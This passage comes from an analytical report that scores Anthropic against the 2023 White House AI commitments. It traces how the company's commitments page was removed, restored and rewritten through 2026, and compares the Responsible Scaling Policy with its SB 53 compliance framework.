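The stricter reading is sensible, though, because a popular general-purpose model will always have some customers in medicine and energy. If ordinary sales count, a company can keep the pledge without changing anything. "Support" also suggests doing more than selling a product. But the researchers didn't apply their rule evenly. OpenAI got the point for working with Color Health, a healthcare company, to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment, and Palantir got it for a partnership with an energy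 company. It is difficult to see why those partnerships count and Pfizer's use of Claude doesn't.

In the early copy of the page, the closest thing to non-commercial support is free Claude credits for researchers, which Anthropic offered for research on AI, not on climate or disease. Large public-benefit programs, such as a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, appear only in the later version.

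The education claims are weaker. The page lists a version of Claude for large organizations, a library of ready-made prompts, academic partnerships and the many small companies that build on Claude. Most of this describes Anthropic's products and customers. The researchers also found courses on using Claude, but gave Anthropic no point because it hadn't aimed them at students, workers or the wider public. Amazon received the point for offering free courses meant to give two million people AI skills.

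None of the 16 companies earned the third point, for helping citizens understand AI, so Anthropic's failure to earn it is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. The researchers rejected Collective Constitutional AI for this point because asking people for their views doesn't teach them how the technology works. They also gave no credit for a $2 million AI education fund that OpenAI had set up with Microsoft, because they judged that it dealt with AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations or impact.

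### The total

Anthropic's points add up to 24 out of 30, or 80%. That put it second to OpenAI, which had 25 (83.3%), and just ahead of Google, which had 23 (76.7%).

| Commitment | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 of 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 of 4 |
| 3. Model weights | 2 of 3 |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 2 of 2 |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4, by default |
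| 6. Public reporting | 7 of 7 |
| 7. Societal-risk research | 2 of 4 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 24 of 30 |

Without the four default points for watermarking, Anthropic has 20 out of 26, or 77%. OpenAI and Google made image and audio models and earned their watermarking points, so their scores stay the same. That leaves Anthropic almost level with Google and further behind OpenAI.

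Anthropic earned 18 of the 19 points for testing, information sharing, security, outside reports and public reporting, but only two of the seven for societal risks and society's greatest challenges. OpenAI earned five of those seven and Google six. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since Anthropic had a fair case for the privacy point and the point on cancer and climate. Even with both points, it would have trailed Google, and its work on public education was thin.

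### The Brennan Center's review

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, also tried to check the White House commitments. In December 2024 it emailed Amazon, Google and Inflection to ask about their progress on these and on the Munich accord on AI and elections. Google and Inflection addressed each of the eight White House commitments. Anthropic probably didn't answer, because the published replies are in alphabetical order and go straight from Amazon's, by Schrantz (2025), to that of the chip designer Arm.

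The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published two months later, covers only the Munich accord, so it provides no evidence on whether Anthropic kept its White House commitments. The reviewers also accepted each company's statements without checking them.

The reviewers did have an earlier letter from Anthropic to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked the accord's signers in May 2024 what they were doing to fulfill it. The Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), notes that the letter covered seven of the accord's eight commitments, leaving out the one on educating the public. The reviewers rated that one "Commitment Not Met", a label they also used when a company had provided no information.

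## February 2025 to 2026: removal, return and revision

By early March 2025, the 2023 White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's page. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, described the deletion in a series of posts on X. People of Color in Tech reported on 6 March that the missing material included the promises to share information on AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse were still on the page.

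The removal could be read as political because it came after President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and after several technology companies had removed diversity language from their websites. But Anthropic kept its pledges on sexual abuse imagery, which also dated from the Biden years, so any attempt to distance itself from the previous administration was incomplete.

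Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the posts, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He added that Anthropic still followed the commitments and was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, but the statements it quotes don't show that. Anthropic could have removed the list on purpose, for instance while reorganizing its website, and still kept the commitments. A reorganization is a plausible cause because Anthropic had renamed the page since its launch.

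Outsiders can't easily test Clark's claim about substance, and the commitments didn't oblige Anthropic to announce the change. The public learned of it because an outside group was watching the page.

### The return, without the labels

The commitments were back by 28 August 2025, when Anthropic listed them fourth among its eight sets of pledges. The exact date of their return is unknown. The early copy of the page also lists them. It is dated November 2024 but includes later edits, so it could come from just before the removal or from after the return.

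The fix was partial. None of the "Related Commitments" lines in the August 2025 version mentions the 2023 White House commitments, although most mention the G7 code. A reader could learn that Anthropic accepted the eight pledges, but not which practices Anthropic thought fulfilled each one.

In 2025 the omission could have been an oversight. That explanation is weaker for the version of 23 July 2026, because Anthropic had by then gone through the labels to add two newer names, the Trusted Tech Alliance and a New Delhi commitment on the impact of frontier AI, and still left out the 2023 White House commitments. The 2024 White House commitments kept their label, and the education passage cites the Pledge to America's Youth, an initiative of the Trump White House. An innocent explanation is that the 2023 pledges overlap so much with the G7 code that Anthropic saw no need to name both.

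It is unclear whether the July 2026 page still lists the 2023 commitments. Its saved text has a heading and an introduction for the list, but no entries for any set of pledges. The saved text could also lack entries if they open only when a reader clicks on them, so their absence is not evidence of a second removal.

The July 2026 page also links to archived copies, one for each half-year since January 2025, which make it easier to prove that something has changed. However, the removal and the return may both have happened in the first half of 2025, so a single copy from that period could show no sign of either. The page has no log of changes, which would have recorded both.

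### What Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic also revised much of what the page says about its practices. The main changes that bear on the White House pledges are:

| Subject | Early copy | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models | With each new model | With each new model family | With each new model family |
| Funding outside evaluations | "Launched an initiative" | "May fund" | "May fund" |
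| Bug bounties | Two private programs, for model safety and security | Private programs, including for flaws in models and security | Programs, including for flaws in classifiers and security |
| Watermarking | Text output only; following developments | Voice output added | Preparing to meet legal deadlines |
| Internal whistleblowing | Nothing | Three channels | Three channels |
| Risk Reports | Nothing | Nothing | Every three to six months |
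| Public benefit | Mostly customers' projects | Mostly customers' projects | Large funded programs |

#### Weaker or vaguer claims

The change to model reports matters most because public reporting was Anthropic's best-documented pledge. In its April 2025 report for the G7, Anthropic still said it published a model card, system card or addendum with each model release. By August, the wording on its commitments page required one only with each new model family. The White House pledge covers every significant new release in scope, so a much stronger model within an existing family would fall under the pledge but not under Anthropic's wording. Anthropic may well still publish a report for every such model.

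The new wording on outside evaluations is also less useful. If a company says it has launched a funding initiative, a reader can ask what it paid for, but "may fund" would be true even if Anthropic never spent a dollar. In all three versions, a separate passage on technical standards describes Anthropic as "launching an initiative" to fund evaluations, which implies that the launch was still under way in July 2026.

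The page no longer calls the bug bounty programs "private", which may mean that Anthropic has opened them to everyone, as it had said it planned to, but the page doesn't make this clear. The safety program now covers flaws in classifiers rather than in the models themselves. The page still gives no figures on what outsiders reported or earned. Anthropic now also claims that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak for its newest classifier system, which a single counterexample would disprove.

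Some time after April 2025, Anthropic dropped "Insider Threat" from the security heading, a change that removed no evidence from the page. The same passage had included "nation-states" in its description of Anthropic's reviews of likely attackers, but by August 2025 it referred only to "sophisticated" attackers. Anthropic also deleted its description of how it monitored Claude's computer use before the 2024 election, which had been the page's only specific example of safeguards on tool use.

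Anthropic replaced its default of not training on user data with an opt-out, which protects users less because many people never change a default. The new claim is easier to check than the earlier promise because anyone with an account can look for the setting, while nobody outside the company can inspect what a model learned from. The page doesn't mention the earlier promise.

#### Watermarking and voice

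By August 2025, Claude could speak its answers. The White House pledge on watermarking covers audio, so Anthropic could no longer rely entirely on the argument that Claude produces only text. The pledge exempts the default voices of AI assistants, and this exemption probably covers Claude's voice, but Anthropic doesn't make that argument on the page.

In August 2025 Anthropic said that Claude did not produce images or video. In July 2026 it said only that Claude did not generate images or video "of people". The newer wording does not rule out other images, although the passage on watermarking still describes Claude's output as text and voice.

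That passage now says Anthropic is preparing to comply with the law "by the relevant legal deadlines". This is better evidence than a promise to follow developments, because a reader can look up the deadlines and see what Anthropic did. New Claude models support text watermarks from 2 August 2026, which was then ten days away.

#### Stronger claims

The page improved most on the eighth pledge, on society's greatest challenges, for which Wang and colleagues had given Anthropic no points. By July 2026 Anthropic had removed Pfizer, BrainBox AI and Juni Learning and listed much larger efforts:

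- a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, which includes research on vaccines and treatments for polio, HPV and preeclampsia
- Claude Corps, a program with an initial $150 million to train 1,000 fellows and pay them to work at nonprofits for a year
- AI tools and training for more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries, through the education network Teach For All
- a $200 million fund for research on how public policy should respond to AI's economic effects.

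These programs name partners, sums or targets that a reader can check. The first would probably meet Wang and colleagues' requirement that a project be for public benefit, and the third might earn the education point. But the sums are mostly promises of future spending, and part of the Gates money comes as credits for using Claude, which probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. Some other entries, such as Claude for Small Business, are products.

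Research on discriminatory outputs, the subject of People of Color in Tech's headline, appears in all three versions. Anthropic has since added research on whether Claude treats political views evenhandedly and released the test for others to run. In August 2025, Anthropic was still working on a tool to detect new child sexual abuse images, and by July 2026 it said it was using one. It also said it was filtering abuse material out of "some" of its training datasets, after previously saying it was "in the process of adopting" such measures.

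Risk Reports are the most useful addition for the safety pledges. In them, Anthropic sets out the threats its systems pose, its response, and whether it should continue to develop and release models. It says that independent outsiders review the reports. Anyone can check whether the reports appear on schedule, but their contents are harder to verify. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, describes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

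The whistleblowing channels are harder to evaluate. Employees can use one for emergencies, another for general concerns, and an anonymous one for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. None of the White House pledges requires such channels, and Anthropic doesn't describe the anonymous one as a place to report breaches of those pledges. Still, employees are the most likely to know whether the company guards its model weights as it claims.

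### One voluntary policy and one legal framework

In the 2024 and 2025 versions, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was Anthropic's only framework for catastrophic risks. The July 2026 page has a second one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which exists because of a California law.

That law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the new framework to 19 December, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and calls Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a plan. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain voluntary and could go further than the law.

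The RSP and the compliance framework now cover different parts of the White House's list of risks. According to the July 2026 page, the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Only the compliance framework is listed as covering radiological threats, which the red-teaming pledge names, and the protection of model weights, which earlier versions of the page never mentioned. For those two subjects, the best evidence is now in the framework, which Anthropic is legally required to publish, rather than on the commitments page.

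How much that document promises is disputed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article that draws on the Midas Project's tracking, Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the RSP and argues that it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore enforces this vague document but not the more detailed RSP. Even a serious breach would cost a company of Anthropic's size little, since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

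Anthropic made its RSP less strict in February 2026. According to Gallagher, the new version dropped the company's core promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. GovAI is more sympathetic to the change than Gallagher is, because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. But it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

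None of the eight White House pledges includes a promise to pause, so Anthropic didn't break them by dropping that promise. But the change does affect how far a reader can trust the page as a summary. On the page, Anthropic says only that it updated the RSP "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". The sentence promising additional safeguards when models reach certain thresholds is unchanged from the early copy. Someone comparing the versions would learn that the policy had changed, but not that it had become weaker.

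When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't abandon safety commitments "quietly". This is an advantage over the 2023 pledges, which Anthropic removed from its page in 2025 without breaking any rule, but it applies only to the practices the law covers.

### Have the 2023 pledges lapsed?

The companies intended their pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so Anthropic could try to argue that its pledges have expired.

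The argument would be weak. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill the governor vetoed. The bill overlaps with the pledges on testing, security and public reports, but mainly for catastrophic risks. It doesn't require companies to watermark images, study bias or work on cancer.

Anthropic could add other laws to the list, such as the EU's AI Act. The White House text doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether the pledges can lapse one at a time. But the White House described the pledges as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", which suggests something broader than one state's transparency law. No such national regime exists. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows events to June 2026, treats a federal framework as a goal and finds that only modest state bills,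 which mirror what companies already do, became law.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and other companies agreed in August 2026 to a US framework that lets them submit new models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. Because it is voluntary, it doesn't trigger the clause either.

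Anthropic has not claimed on its page, including in the July 2026 version, that the 2023 pledges have lapsed. It also has not withdrawn Clark's March 2025 assurance that the company still follows them.

### Other reports that rely on the page

Anthropic also uses the page to answer other organizations' questions. In its April 2025 G7 report, it answered most of the OECD-run questionnaire by naming a section of the Transparency Hub. When asked whether it had a program to detect insider threats and how it limited access to model weights, Anthropic pointed to the security passage, which covered neither topic.

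The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), part of the nonprofit's effort to grade AI companies on safety, got similar answers. Anthropic gave no reason when asked why its whistleblowing policy wasn't public. It referred to the commitments page and said it expected to share more soon. When asked which organizations had tested its most capable model before release, and for what risks, it cited its system cards and the same page, which doesn't show which organizations tested which models.

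The referral can also make the evidence circular, because Anthropic labels much of the page as an answer to the G7 code, and its report on the code refers readers back to the page. The report does contain one item that neither the August 2025 nor the July 2026 version of the page mentions. Anthropic says there that it signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, which is better evidence for the second White House pledge than membership of the Forum alone.

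Because the page keeps changing, these answers can change too. In the April 2025 report, Anthropic answers a question about privacy by pointing to the passage on personal data. In that passage, Anthropic probably still promised at the time not to train on users' data by default, but in July 2026 the passage described the opt-out instead. OECD (2026) has since revised the questionnaire and invites companies to update their reports every year, so Anthropic could put its answers in the report itself.
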